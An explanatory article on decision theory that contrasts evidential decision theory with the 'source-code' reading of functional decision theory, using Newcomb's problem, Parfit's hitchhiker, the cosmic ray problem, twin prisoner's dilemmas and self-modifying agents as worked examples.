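# Choosing which source code to run and choosing an act as evidence: two accounts of choice in decision theory

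## What are the two accounts of choice, and which problems separate them?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what will follow. The agent may be a person, a company or a computer program; it needs only beliefs, preferences and more than one option. Much of the argument in the field is about what an agent evaluates when it weighs its options. In evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent treats its own act as evidence and picks the act it would be gladdest to learn it had performed. The source-code account starts from the thought that every agent runs some program. The question is then which program the agent should be running, or how its program should behave, and the account has no place for a free act that nobody could have foreseen.

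*Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory*, a post by Stephen Casper on the forum LessWrong, argued for the source-code account as the right way to understand functional decision theory, a newer rival to EDT. In the comments, a reader described a choice between two source codes, one that pays a driver after being rescued from the desert and one that doesn't. The reader asked what the source-code account implies about "how I pick which of these source codes to run", and how that differs from EDT's picture of choice. The reader suspected that the question might be badly framed. It is awkward, since whatever does the picking is presumably already running some code.

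### Acts, policies and programs

An *act* is one thing done on one occasion, such as taking an umbrella this morning. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards, and the *expected utility* of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose carrying the umbrella lowers the agent's utility by 1 and getting soaked lowers it by 10. The radio forecast is either "showers", which means a 40% chance of rain, or "clear", which means 5%. After "showers", leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.4 × −10 = −4, and taking it has −1. After "clear", leaving it has −0.5 and taking it still has −1. So the agent should take the umbrella after "showers" and leave it after "clear".

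Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, the paper that gave functional decision theory its name, write the general rule in a form that covers all the rival theories. The agent should perform the act *a* that maximises

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) · U(oⱼ)

Here the oⱼ are the possible outcomes, U(oⱼ) is the utility of each, and x is the agent's *observation history*, meaning everything it has observed so far (in the example, the forecast). P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) is the probability that outcome oⱼ comes about in the hypothetical scenario where the agent performs *a* after observing x. The theories use the same utilities and the same rule of maximising expected utility. They differ in how the agent should construct the hypothetical scenario, which the hooked arrow represents.

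A *policy* is a function from every possible observation history to an act. With two forecasts and two acts, there are four policies: always take the umbrella, never take it, take it only after "showers", and take it only after "clear". *Source code* is the particular program that implements a policy, and many programs can implement the same one. One program might store a table with two lines, "showers: take" and "clear: leave". Another might store no answers and work through the arithmetic above every morning. The two may have no lines of code in common, but they implement the same policy because they produce the same act after every forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which may differ in design but will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 if both work properly.

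An agent that chooses a program also fixes its policy, but many different programs could implement the same policy. "Pays up after a rescue" describes what a program does in one situation, and many programs fit that description, so the reader's two "source codes" aren't quite source codes.

None of this matters much when choosing whether to take an umbrella, because the weather doesn't depend on what anyone expects the agent to do. It starts to matter when there is a *predictor*, which is anything that forecasts the agent's behaviour and lets the forecast affect the payoffs. A predictor could in principle reward the program itself, for instance by paying a bonus to every agent that decides by looking up a table. But the predictors in the two stories below respond only to a forecast of the act, however the agent arrives at it.

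### Three readings of the same formula

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it, given what it has observed. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Under functional decision theory (FDT), it chooses whichever output of its decision function gives the best result, counting everything that depends on that output.

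The contrast between EDT and CDT is the older one, and it can be put in statistical terms. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, considers a population of agents. EDT evaluates an act by the average utility among the agents who perform it. CDT evaluates it by the average utility there would be if an outside intervention made every agent perform it. These averages can differ a good deal. For example, rain falls more often on people who carry umbrellas than on people who don't, because people carry them when rain looks likely, but making everyone carry an umbrella would not cause rain.

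EDT handles that example sensibly. An agent that has heard the radio forecast conditions on it, and given the forecast, carrying an umbrella is no further evidence of rain (assuming that nobody has a better source than the radio). EDT and CDT then give the same advice. Yudkowsky and Soares say that EDT, CDT and FDT agree in settings where events correlate with the agent's act only if the act causes them. A good predictor breaks this condition, because its prediction correlates with a later act that cannot have caused it.

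FDT is close to the source-code account, and Casper's post treats that account as the proper explanation of FDT, but the two are worth distinguishing. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent holds its decision process fixed and asks what would follow if that process reached a different conclusion, rather than what would have happened if it had used a different process. Casper complains that the usual presentations of FDT, including theirs, miss the advantage of asking what type of agent one wants to be.

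Sjölander describes decades of debate over these theories without consensus, most of it about "exotic" problems that involve a highly accurate predictor. He puts part of the blame on loose definitions, since authors often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. Both of the stories that follow have dollar amounts attached, but whether the agent who ends up richest has chosen best is one of the things in dispute.

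### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in the late 1960s. In the version used here, an agent faces two boxes, a clear one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time predicted which the agent would do. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. She then went away, and the agent knows all of this.

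| | The opaque box holds $1,000,000 | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The dollars stand for utility, so the million is worth exactly a thousand times as much to the agent as the thousand. Different choices therefore can't be explained by differences in how much people value additional money.

The 99% figure has to mean that, whichever act the agent performs, there is a 99% chance that the predictor forecast that act. An overall record of 99% is not enough, because a predictor could achieve it by always forecasting "only the opaque box" in a population where 99% of people take only that box. Her forecast would then carry no information about any particular agent. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the figure to each act. In their version, either the agent takes only the opaque box and it is 99% likely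 to be full, or the agent takes both boxes and the opaque one is 99% likely to be empty.

According to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), both boxes in Nozick's own version were opaque, and he gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy, saying only that the person choosing has "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Later versions make one box clear, which doesn't change the problem's structure, and give the accuracy as a percentage. The percentage varies between authors, and the 2008 chapter uses 90%.

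Nozick retold the story for a general audience in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). The predictor is a "Being", perhaps a graduate student from another planet who is testing a theory of human psychology and measures people's brains before forecasting. To deter dodging, Nozick has the Being leave the second box empty if he forecasts that someone will let a random event decide. Nozick also specifies that the Being makes his forecast, then fills the box or leaves it empty, before the person chooses.

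Gardner's readers sent in solutions after a July 1973 column, and Nozick went through the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox. Of the writers, 89 would take only the second box, 37 would take both, five recommended some form of cheating, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four held that such a predictor could not exist without contradiction. The letter writers were hardly a random sample, so the ratio is weak evidence of how people in general would choose, but the disagreement has lasted.

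### Parfit's hitchhiker

The desert in the reader's question comes from a second problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city, but only if she agrees to go to a cash machine on arrival and hand over $1,000. Nothing can force her to pay once they are there, but the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. If she reaches the city, should she pay?

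The story can end in three ways. The agent may reach the city and pay $1,000, or reach it and pay nothing, or the driver may leave her behind, which is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

The driver is a predictor in the sense defined above, but only with one more assumption. A lie detector detects what a person believes she will do, while the payoffs are supposed to depend on what she actually does. Someone might sincerely promise to pay and then change her mind at the cash machine, which the driver could not have detected by reading her face in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore assume agents who are smart enough to know what they would do on arrival. The driver's reading of an agent's intentions is then a forecast of her act, so an agent who would pay gets the ride 99 times in 100, and an agent who would not pay gets it once in 100.

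The name comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, but his own story is milder and makes a different point. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down as he drives through a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and promises a great reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. In the story, Parfit is "transparent", meaning he cannot lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning he often acts on desires other than self-interest but never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows he would break his promise, and because he is transparent, the stranger knows it too. The stranger drives off, and Parfit is stuck in the desert "throughout the night".

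In the first version, nobody's life is in danger and the ride has no price. There is also no error rate, because a transparent person's lies are always detected. The later version adds the mortal danger, the fare and a 1% chance of a mistake, along with the numbers needed to calculate expected utility.

The bigger change is in the question. Parfit was challenging the Self-interest Theory, not comparing decision theories. The Self-interest Theory says that each person's one supremely rational ultimate aim is that his own life go as well as possible for him. Parfit meant the desert story to show that the theory can be "indirectly individually self-defeating", his term for a theory whose aims a person achieves less well, on the whole, if he tries to achieve them. The man is harmed by his disposition never to be self-denying, and he would have done better if he had been disposed to keep his promises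 even when doing so was worse for him.

Parfit also considered whether the stranded man could escape the problem by deciding, there in the desert, to keep his promise, since making this decision would be better for him. Parfit thought he could not: "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." The man can decide to pay only if he believes that he will stop being never self-denying, and Parfit assumes that he would believe this only if it were true.

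Parfit thus asks which disposition it would be better for a person to have when the stranger looks him over. Yudkowsky and Soares ask about an act, at a moment when the agent already knows that the driver took her. In this the hitchhiker also differs from the agent in Newcomb's problem, who has to choose while the opaque box is still shut. The reader in Casper's thread confused Parfit's question with Yudkowsky and Soares's. "Pay up after a rescue" is a disposition, but the reader asked how an agent picks it, as though it were an act.

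## What does an agent do when it chooses, according to evidential decision theory?

An agent that follows EDT chooses among acts and nothing else. The rule takes the general formula for expected utility and replaces the hooked arrow with ordinary conditional probability:

EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(U | x, a), where E(U | x, a) = Σⱼ P(oⱼ | x, a) · U(oⱼ)

P stands for the agent's own probabilities and x, as before, for everything it has observed. "Argmax" means the act *a* that maximizes the expression after it. To evaluate an act, the agent discards every possibility in which it does something else, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and averages the utility of what is left. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a person could follow the formula step by step, or a programmer could build it into a machine.

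### Acts as news

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the rule its best-known interpretation in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He gave each proposition, or claim that is either true or false, a "desirability", which is the average utility the agent should expect if the proposition is true. "It will rain tomorrow" has a desirability, and so does "I will take my umbrella tomorrow". Acts are the propositions that the agent can make true, and they get no special treatment in this framework, as Wlodek Rabinowicz notes in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002).

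Desirability measures how welcome it would be to learn that a proposition is true. Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), a book-length defence of EDT, introduces the theory under the heading "Preference over news items". On this view, choosing is making true whichever available proposition would be the best news.

The agent doesn't care about hearing good news for its own sake. Under EDT, she would gain nothing by bribing her doctor to report that she is healthy, because she would know about the bribe and the report would then be no evidence of health. Still, the philosopher David Lewis complained that EDT leads agents to "manage the news", and his complaint has a basis, because an act can be evidence of good things that it does nothing to cause.

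It is also odd to treat one's own act as news, because an act is something people perform and not something they normally learn about. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace this contrast to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that a possible act is "something it is within our power to make true or false", not something whose truth we are trying to discover. Most of the difficulties with EDT's account of choice come from treating the same proposition both as something to learn and as something to make true.

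### What an act reveals about the agent

An act is evidence about its causes as well as its effects. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If she picks up the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. They use the example to argue that "if she takes the $1" and "if she had taken the $1" are different suppositions, and that only the second should guide choice. But the agent usually knows whether she has met such a man, so taking the $1 tells her nothing more about him. The example better describes what an onlooker would infer.

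The agent may be uncertain about her own character, or about the program she is running. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an EDT agent, Eve, who faces Newcomb's problem and reasons that if she takes only the opaque box, she is very likely predisposed to do so. In their diagram of her beliefs, an arrow from her act to her predisposition represents this correlation. Eve doesn't think that her act causes her predisposition.

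The same inference applies to source code. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to give money away and thinks it equally likely that it runs program G, which gives in this situation, or program K, which keeps the money. Conditional on giving, it is certain that it runs G. If there were a third program that also gives, giving would rule out K and leave the relative probabilities of the other two unchanged. So the agent learns from the act only that its code produces this act in this situation.

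An agent following EDT therefore never makes a separate choice of code, which is the choice the reader in Casper's thread asked about. It chooses an act and learns something about its code from doing so. Because it is uncertain about its code beforehand, it takes this evidence into account when it ranks the acts. If programs that give tend to fare better than programs that keep, that counts in favour of giving.

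### Acts with probability zero

All this assumes that the agent doesn't already know what it will do. The usual definition of conditional probability is a ratio:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If P(A) is zero, the ratio is undefined. An agent that is certain it will keep the money has no possibilities in which it gives, so it has nothing to average. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the rule, the agent does not consider such acts.

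The results can be absurd. If Eve is certain that she will take $1 when she could have $100, she can't evaluate taking the $100, so she takes the $1, and her certainty proves accurate. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with the general point, from 1977, that an EDT agent with sufficiently extreme beliefs about her own acts can end up doing anything, whatever she knows about the world.

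Rabinowicz mentions that the mathematics could be changed to let an agent have a probability for B given A even when A has probability zero. The more common defence of EDT is that nobody should be completely certain of her own acts, because at the very least a cosmic ray might strike her brain and make her take the $100. Every option then has a positive probability, so the formula always gives an answer, though the answer may still be bad.

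### The cosmic ray problem

Yudkowsky and Soares devised the cosmic ray problem to show this. An agent must again choose between $1 and $100. There is a vanishingly small probability that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns this has happened, she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up.

Suppose Eve believes that she almost always takes the $1, and that she takes the $100 only when a ray strikes her. Taking the $100 would then be evidence that she faces a $1,000 bill, for a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1. Her belief is accurate, because she does take the $100 only when a ray strikes.

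How strong does her belief about herself have to be? Let ε be the probability of a ray, and let r be the probability that she would take the $100 if no ray interfered. She can end up with $100 either because she meant to take it and no ray struck, or because she meant to take the $1 and a ray did strike. So

P(ray | takes $100) = (1 − r)ε / [(1 − r)ε + r(1 − ε)]

The expected utility of taking the $100 is $100 minus $1,000 times this probability. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, the figures are as follows.

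| Probability that she would take the $100 without a ray | P(ray, given that she takes $100) | Expected utility of taking $100 | Expected utility of taking $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $100.00 | $1.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | $99.00 | $1.00 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 | −$400.00 | $1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | −$900.00 | $1.00 |

According to EDT, an agent who takes the $1 in 999 cases out of 1,000 should still take the $100. EDT recommends the $1 only if she thinks she is less than about nine times as likely to choose the $100 unprompted as to be struck by a ray. That would be a surprising thing to believe about herself when the alternative is only a dollar. But the opposite belief is just as stable, so her choice depends on what she already believed about herself. If she is sure that she takes the $100 unless a ray strikes, then taking the $1 is evidence that she will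 face the hospital bill, and she takes the $100.

EDT conditions on what she does, so when her intention is nearly certain, an act that goes against it is strong evidence of interference, and the hospital cost counts against that act. The hospital cost would cancel out if EDT conditioned on her intention instead, because a ray is equally likely whichever bill she means to take. An agent following CDT or FDT would treat the correlation between the act and the ray as irrelevant and take the $100.

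Yudkowsky and Soares blame conditioning itself, because an EDT agent cannot suppose that she breaks a correlation between her act and the rest of the world. But they acknowledge that the formula takes P as given and doesn't settle how an agent should arrive at consistent beliefs about her own acts. If Eve had no good reason to be so sure that she takes the $1, the mistake may lie in her beliefs rather than in conditioning.

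### Can an agent predict an act while deciding on it?

Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent should have any such beliefs. Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of their claim. On the weak thesis, an agent doesn't assign probability 0 or 1 to any of the options she is choosing among. On the strong thesis, she doesn't assign them any probabilities at all.

Spohn defended the strong thesis by considering bets. Normally we can measure a person's probability for an event by dividing the price she would pay for a bet on it by the prize. If she regards $90 as a fair price for a bet that pays $200, her probability is 45%. This method fails for bets on her own acts. Suppose an agent would need an extra $4 to prefer act A to act B. If a bet on A costs $10 and pays $15, she gains $5 by doing A, so she should take the bet and do A. If the bet costs $4 and pays $6, she would gain only $2,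 so she should turn it down. The ratio of price to prize is the same in both cases, so it doesn't measure a probability for A. Spohn also argued more simply that an agent picks the act she likes best however probable it is, so its probability plays no role in her choice.

Isaac Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, takes the betting argument further. Suppose an agent prefers *a* to *b*, and someone offers her a bet that pays a prize if she does *a*. Since she can accept the bet and do *a*, she should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize. If bets measure probabilities, she must then be certain that she will do *a*. But by the weak thesis, an agent who is certain that she won't do *b* no longer has *b* as an option. Her only options are then the ones it would be rational to take, so principles of rational choice never rule anything out. Levi avoids this result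 by refusing to assign probabilities to the options.

Rabinowicz replies that being willing to do two things together doesn't imply being willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be glad to swerve and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he isn't sure he will swerve. Similarly, an agent who isn't sure she will do *a* may hesitate to pay the full prize for a bet on it. Levi answers that this doubt can't arise. If accepting the bet and doing *a* are both up to her, she can choose to do both, and if she can't choose both, she isn't deliberating about *a*.

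Levi seems right about the bets, and Rabinowicz concedes that agents can't have ordinary betting rates for the acts they are deciding on. He concludes that an agent can have a probability for such an act without a matching betting rate. If she had good evidence yesterday about what she would do today, she still has it when she starts to deliberate, and it is hard to see why she should have to ignore it. Her estimate may even be useful, since she needn't spend much time on an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose. In Levi's later account, an agent can have such probabilities without incoherence, but they are a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), rejects the betting arguments along with several others, and suggests many uses for these probabilities.

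The strong thesis, if true, would damage EDT less than the P(A) in the denominator of the ratio above suggests. As Rabinowicz points out, the formula uses only the probabilities of outcomes given acts, and an agent might have those without having probabilities for the acts themselves. Jeffrey's original theory did imply probabilities for acts, so it would need weaker assumptions.

An agent can commit herself to a probability for her own act without noticing. In Newcomb's problem, suppose she believes that the predictor is right 99% of the time about each act, and also that each kind of forecast comes true 99% of the time. Rabinowicz's equations then imply that she is 50% likely to take only the opaque box. If she holds only the first belief, the probability of her own act is not fixed, and EDT can still rank the two acts.

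The strong thesis would also rule out the cosmic ray problem as stated. Eve thinks that rays are very rare, that taking the $100 means one has struck, and that taking the $1 means none has. Together these beliefs imply that her probability of taking the $100 equals the probability of a ray, and the strong thesis rules out her having any such probability. But she could give up her estimate of how common rays are and keep the two conditional beliefs, and she would still take the $1. So the strong thesis alone doesn't prevent that choice, and it also matters where her conditional beliefs came from.

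### Evidence from the agent's point of view

An onlooker who has watched Eve take $1 a million times and now sees her reach for the $100 could reasonably suspect that a cosmic ray caused this. Eve is in a different position because she doesn't have to wait to find out which bill she means to take.

The philosopher James Joyce criticizes the strong thesis, but his Evidential Autonomy Thesis, as Liu and Price report it, allows a rational agent who is deliberating to ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi both accept something close to this principle, and that their disagreement is largely about words, such as whether an intention counts as a kind of belief. They compare the principle to how people answer questions about their own beliefs. Someone asked whether she believes it is raining considers the weather, not her own mind. In the same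 way, an agent who wonders what she is about to do settles the matter by considering what to do.

If Eve may set aside her record of taking the $1, evidential decision theory no longer gives her bad advice. Her only reason for connecting the $100 with a ray was her confidence that she would never take it on purpose. Without that confidence, a ray is equally likely given either act, and she takes the $100. The principle doesn't change the theory's advice in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor's 99% accuracy about each act isn't evidence about which act the agent will perform.

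Huw Price defends EDT in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011) by proposing that it is part of the nature of causation that beliefs about it constrain the conditional probabilities an EDT agent uses. EDT and CDT would then be "subjective and objective faces of the same practical coin". Price thinks the agent should take one box when the predictor is as uncanny as the one in the standard Newcomb story. In more realistic cases he sides with CDT, and argues that defenders of EDT should too. *Egan and Agents*, which discusses Price's defence, offers a blunter remedy, in which the agent replaces her real conditional probabilities with fictive ones that are equal for every act whenever EDT would mislead her. This removes the problem of the ray, but the formula no longer uses what the agent believes.

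Ahmed also draws on first-person epistemology, the study of how people know about themselves, to argue that an option's value as a symptom matters more than its causal role. Liu and Price list him among the critics of the strong thesis, so a defender of EDT can take the agent's standpoint seriously without denying that she has probabilities for her own acts.

The appeal to the agent's point of view has a limit. Suppose reliable records of many other people showed that 99 in 100 of those who took the $100 had been struck by a ray, and Eve had no reason to think herself different. She couldn't dismiss this as a prediction of her own choice, because it would be evidence about what accompanies the act. EDT would again recommend taking the $1. The two sides in the smoking lesion problem disagree about whether this kind of choice is a mistake. The "tickle defence" in that debate makes a similar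 appeal to what the agent knows about herself.

### Does the rule need free will?

The rule compares several acts, but an agent whose behaviour follows from earlier conditions will perform only one of them. If the others are impossible, comparing them may seem pointless.

The usual answer is compatibilist, treating free choice as compatible with determinism. An act is open to the agent if she would perform it if her deliberation favoured it, and if she hasn't yet settled whether her deliberation will favour it. The past may well determine what she decides, but it does so through her deliberation. Rabinowicz quotes Kant's remark that a man's conduct could be as predictable as an eclipse and the man still be free. Liu and Price cite the philosopher David Velleman, who speaks of "epistemic freedom" with respect to one's own acts, and an EDT agent needs little more than that.

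Determinism can be used to argue for EDT. Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic and an agent gets $1 for raising her hand today. She also gets $1,000 if the state of the world last Monday was one that leads, by those laws, to her keeping her hand down. No predictor is involved. An EDT agent keeps her hand down and gets $1,000. A CDT agent reasons that she can't change Monday's state and that raising her hand adds $1 whatever that state was, so she raises it and gets $1. Her calculation gave some weight to getting $1,001 by raising her hand after a Monday that led to her keeping it down, which the laws of nature rule out.

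Ahmed has described cases of this general kind. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Boris Kment accepts that they support EDT, although he thinks Newcomb cases support CDT. He proposes that an agent should use EDT when she evaluates an act on the assumption that facts beyond her causal influence determine what she does. This gives EDT a narrower role than Ahmed would, but it covers an agent who knows she is running a deterministic program on a fixed input.

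EDT, like the source-code account, doesn't require acts to be unpredictable. An EDT agent can accept that someone ran an exact copy of her program yesterday and wrote down what it did, as long as she hasn't read the result.

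## What could it mean to choose which source code to run?

People mean different things when they describe choosing as a choice of source code. Some imagine a designer who writes a program and deploys it, and others imagine a program that edits itself. Still others mean an ordinary decision, which they describe as settling what a fixed program does. In each description, a different part of the situation can vary while the rest is held constant.

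| Who or what chooses | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A designer, before the problem starts | The program the agent will run | The designer's own way of choosing |
| A running agent that can edit itself | The program it will run from now on | The program it has run so far, and every forecast already made |
| An agent facing one decision | The output of its decision function for what it has observed | The decision function |
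| An agent settling a whole policy | The outputs for everything it might observe | The procedure that picks the policy |

The *prisoner's dilemma* shows the differences. Two players each cooperate or defect, without communicating. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses the following payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
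|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In their version, the players are identical deterministic programs, and both know it. They will do the same thing, so the only possible results are 2 each and 1 each. An agent that follows CDT defects anyway. Its act has no effect on its twin's, so it assigns a fixed probability p to its twin cooperating, and expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting.

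### A designer installs a program

Suppose a programmer is writing the code that both players will run. Each player gets 2 if her program cooperates and 1 if it defects. Her choice causally affects both players, so she can follow CDT and still conclude that the program should cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein agree that an agent built to play against a perfect copy of itself shouldn't follow CDT.

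In *Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory*, Casper applies the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. The agent's program exists before the predictor makes her forecast and is still running when the agent reaches the boxes, so it affects both the forecast and the act without anything happening backwards in time. A designer who follows CDT can see that installing a program that takes only the opaque box will cause the predictor to fill that box. Casper sees FDT as CDT applied to this earlier choice of program, and he wishes its inventors had called it "meta-causal". He thinks the CDT agent's mistake is being a CDT agent, not taking both boxes, since the opaque box is already empty by the time it chooses.

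*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026), a blog post, puts a similar idea into code. It represents the environment as a function that takes a policy and returns a utility. A search runs the environment once for each candidate policy and keeps the policy with the highest utility. In the post's version of the twin game, the environment calls the candidate policy twice, once for each player. "Always cooperate" yields 10 and "always defect" yields −5, so the search returns "always cooperate". The code for Newcomb's problem also calls the policy twice, once for the prediction and once for the act.

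To get CDT's answer in Newcomb's problem, the post adds a line of code that overwrites the agent's act after the prediction. It compares this to a cosmic ray that strikes the agent's hardware at the last moment and makes a one-boxing program take both boxes. If agents could override their own programs in ways no predictor could foresee, taking both boxes would be right. If they can change only the policy, at "compile time" (before the program runs), they should take one box. The post treats the dispute as one about what kind of intervention the environment allows.

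Some games let the players submit programs quite literally. Moshe Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), considers players who each hand in a program, after which each program receives the text of both as input and then makes its move. One program he considers follows this rule:

    if the other program's text is identical to mine: cooperate
    otherwise: defect

If both players submit it, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits a different program, the texts no longer match, so her opponent's program defects, and she gets 1 if her own program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in the ordinary game, where a player always gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating.

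Two copies of "always defect" are also in equilibrium, so a player still needs some idea of what her opponent will submit. But she risks very little by submitting the program that checks for a match. Against an opponent that ignores its text, it defects and so does as well as "always defect", and against a copy of itself it gets 2 instead of 1.

In this game, the outcome depends on the programs' source code and not only on their policies. If someone added a blank line to one of the two programs, its instructions would stay the same, but both programs would defect. The players also don't need an unusual decision theory. Each player's submission causally affects what the other's program reads, so CDT can evaluate it like any other act.

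The word "choose" makes sense if the question is about a designer, because a designer can compare programs and install one. But this reading doesn't separate the theories. An evidential designer would also install a one-boxing program, since learning that she had done so would be good news. The reading also leaves out the agent who is already in front of the boxes. One commenter on Casper's post objected that FDT should apply to people, who don't control their source code. Casper answered that people can install new habits and ways of thinking. That's true, but a habit formed after the forecast can't affect it. Another commenter compared the designer's choice to setting a robot's code before it goes to work, and asked why an agent already in the world should care what such a designer would have picked.

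### A running agent rewrites itself

An agent that can edit its own code can act as its own designer, but only from the moment it starts editing. Suppose a robot that follows CDT gets a chance to rewrite itself at noon. It knows it will face Newcomb's problem twice that evening, with a different predictor each time. One predictor examined the robot at 11 a.m. and has already filled her box or left it empty. The other will examine it at 1 p.m.

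The robot writes its new code at noon, so the code will causally affect the forecast made at one o'clock. If the code takes only that predictor's opaque box, she is 99% likely to fill it, so the robot writes code that will take only that box. The new code can't affect the contents of the other predictor's opaque box, because she made her forecast at eleven. Code that takes both of her boxes will get $1,000 more than code that takes only the opaque one, whether that box is full or empty, so the robot writes code that will take both. If she predicts well, she foresaw this and left the opaque box empty.

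The two predictors may be equally accurate and use the same method. The robot treats them differently only because one of them looked before noon. A comment on Casper's post uses the name "Son-of-CDT" for the program that a CDT agent would write for itself, and notes that, according to CDT, it is too late once the moment for rewriting has passed.

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) presents FDT's predecessor, timeless decision theory (TDT). Yudkowsky imagines people who can make irrevocable resolutions. A CDT agent who can do this should resolve to take one box before the predictor examines him, because the resolution will cause the predictor to fill that box. Yudkowsky says that all decision theories agree on this, even if the CDT agent later wishes he could take both boxes. He also argues that CDT and EDT agents who can modify themselves would choose to imitate TDT on a large class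 of problems. The robot example shows why a CDT agent wouldn't do so on every problem.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that a binding commitment of this kind turns the later self into an automaton, which carries out the plan without making a decision based on its information and goals at the time. On this view, the robot chose at noon, and in the evening it just does what it wrote. But the rewrite at noon was also an act, and the robot evaluated it with the theory it was already running. Self-modification therefore gives an agent one more act to consider, but the agent still needs a theory for choosing among acts.

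Soares and Fallenstein also consider timing in the twin game. They say CDT is right that a programmer who can change one player's code after the copying but before the game should make that player defect. The other player still has the old code, so defecting gains 1 point whatever that code does.

This holds when an outside programmer edits only one of the players. Suppose instead that each player can rewrite itself, and that both are still identical when they decide whether to do so. If one rewrites itself to defect, so will the other, and both get 1. The players face the original dilemma again, with "rewrite" and "leave alone" in place of "defect" and "cooperate".

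### The agent settles the output of a fixed function

In TDT and FDT, the agent's code is fixed. In TDT, a decision is the output of a computation that may be running in more than one place. If two calculators are working out the same sum, a person who doesn't know the answer isn't separately uncertain about each display. A diagram of her beliefs should have one point for the answer and an arrow from it to each calculator. Similarly, a diagram of the twin game has one point for the output of the players' shared decision function and an arrow from it to each player's act.

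FDT's rule can be written much like EDT's:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P again stands for the agent's probabilities and x for what it has observed. G is a diagram of what depends on what, logically as well as causally. The *do* operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It cuts all the arrows leading into a point in the diagram, sets that point to a chosen value, and follows the consequences along the arrows leading out. CDT applies this operator to the agent's physical act, while FDT applies it to the output of the decision function.

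The equation isn't circular, even though FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides. On the left it stands for the answer the agent is trying to find. On the right it labels a point in the diagram, and the agent can suppose that this point has one value or another before knowing which is correct, so it doesn't need the answer in order to start deliberating.

EDT's rule uses probabilities conditional on the observation x, whereas FDT's rule uses x only to identify which output the agent is settling and doesn't condition the expected utility on having observed it. This difference doesn't matter in the twin game, where neither player observes anything relevant, but it will in the desert example.

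In the twin game, an FDT agent first supposes that its function outputs "cooperate". Both arrows carry this value, so both players cooperate and the agent gets 2. It then supposes that the function outputs "defect", in which case both players defect and it gets 1. The CDT agent expected 2p + 1 from defecting because it supposed a change in its own act while holding its twin's act fixed.

The FDT agent never considers having a different program. It must, however, suppose that its function produces an output that the function may not actually produce. Such a supposition is called a *logical counterfactual*, and nobody yet has a complete account of how to evaluate one.

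A commenter on Casper's post disputes his restatement for this reason. The commenter writes that an agent that follows this kind of theory "does not in the moment choose which algorithm to have", but chooses what its fixed algorithm outputs. Suppose a predictor offers $1,000,000 if the state of the universe one minute ago logically implied that the agent would now raise its hand, and someone else offers $1,000 for keeping the hand still. The agent raises its hand. According to the commenter, it has determined a fact about the past without changing anything, because it was true all along that the hand would go up. A CDT agent would keep its hand still, unless it had been able to rewrite itself before that minute began.

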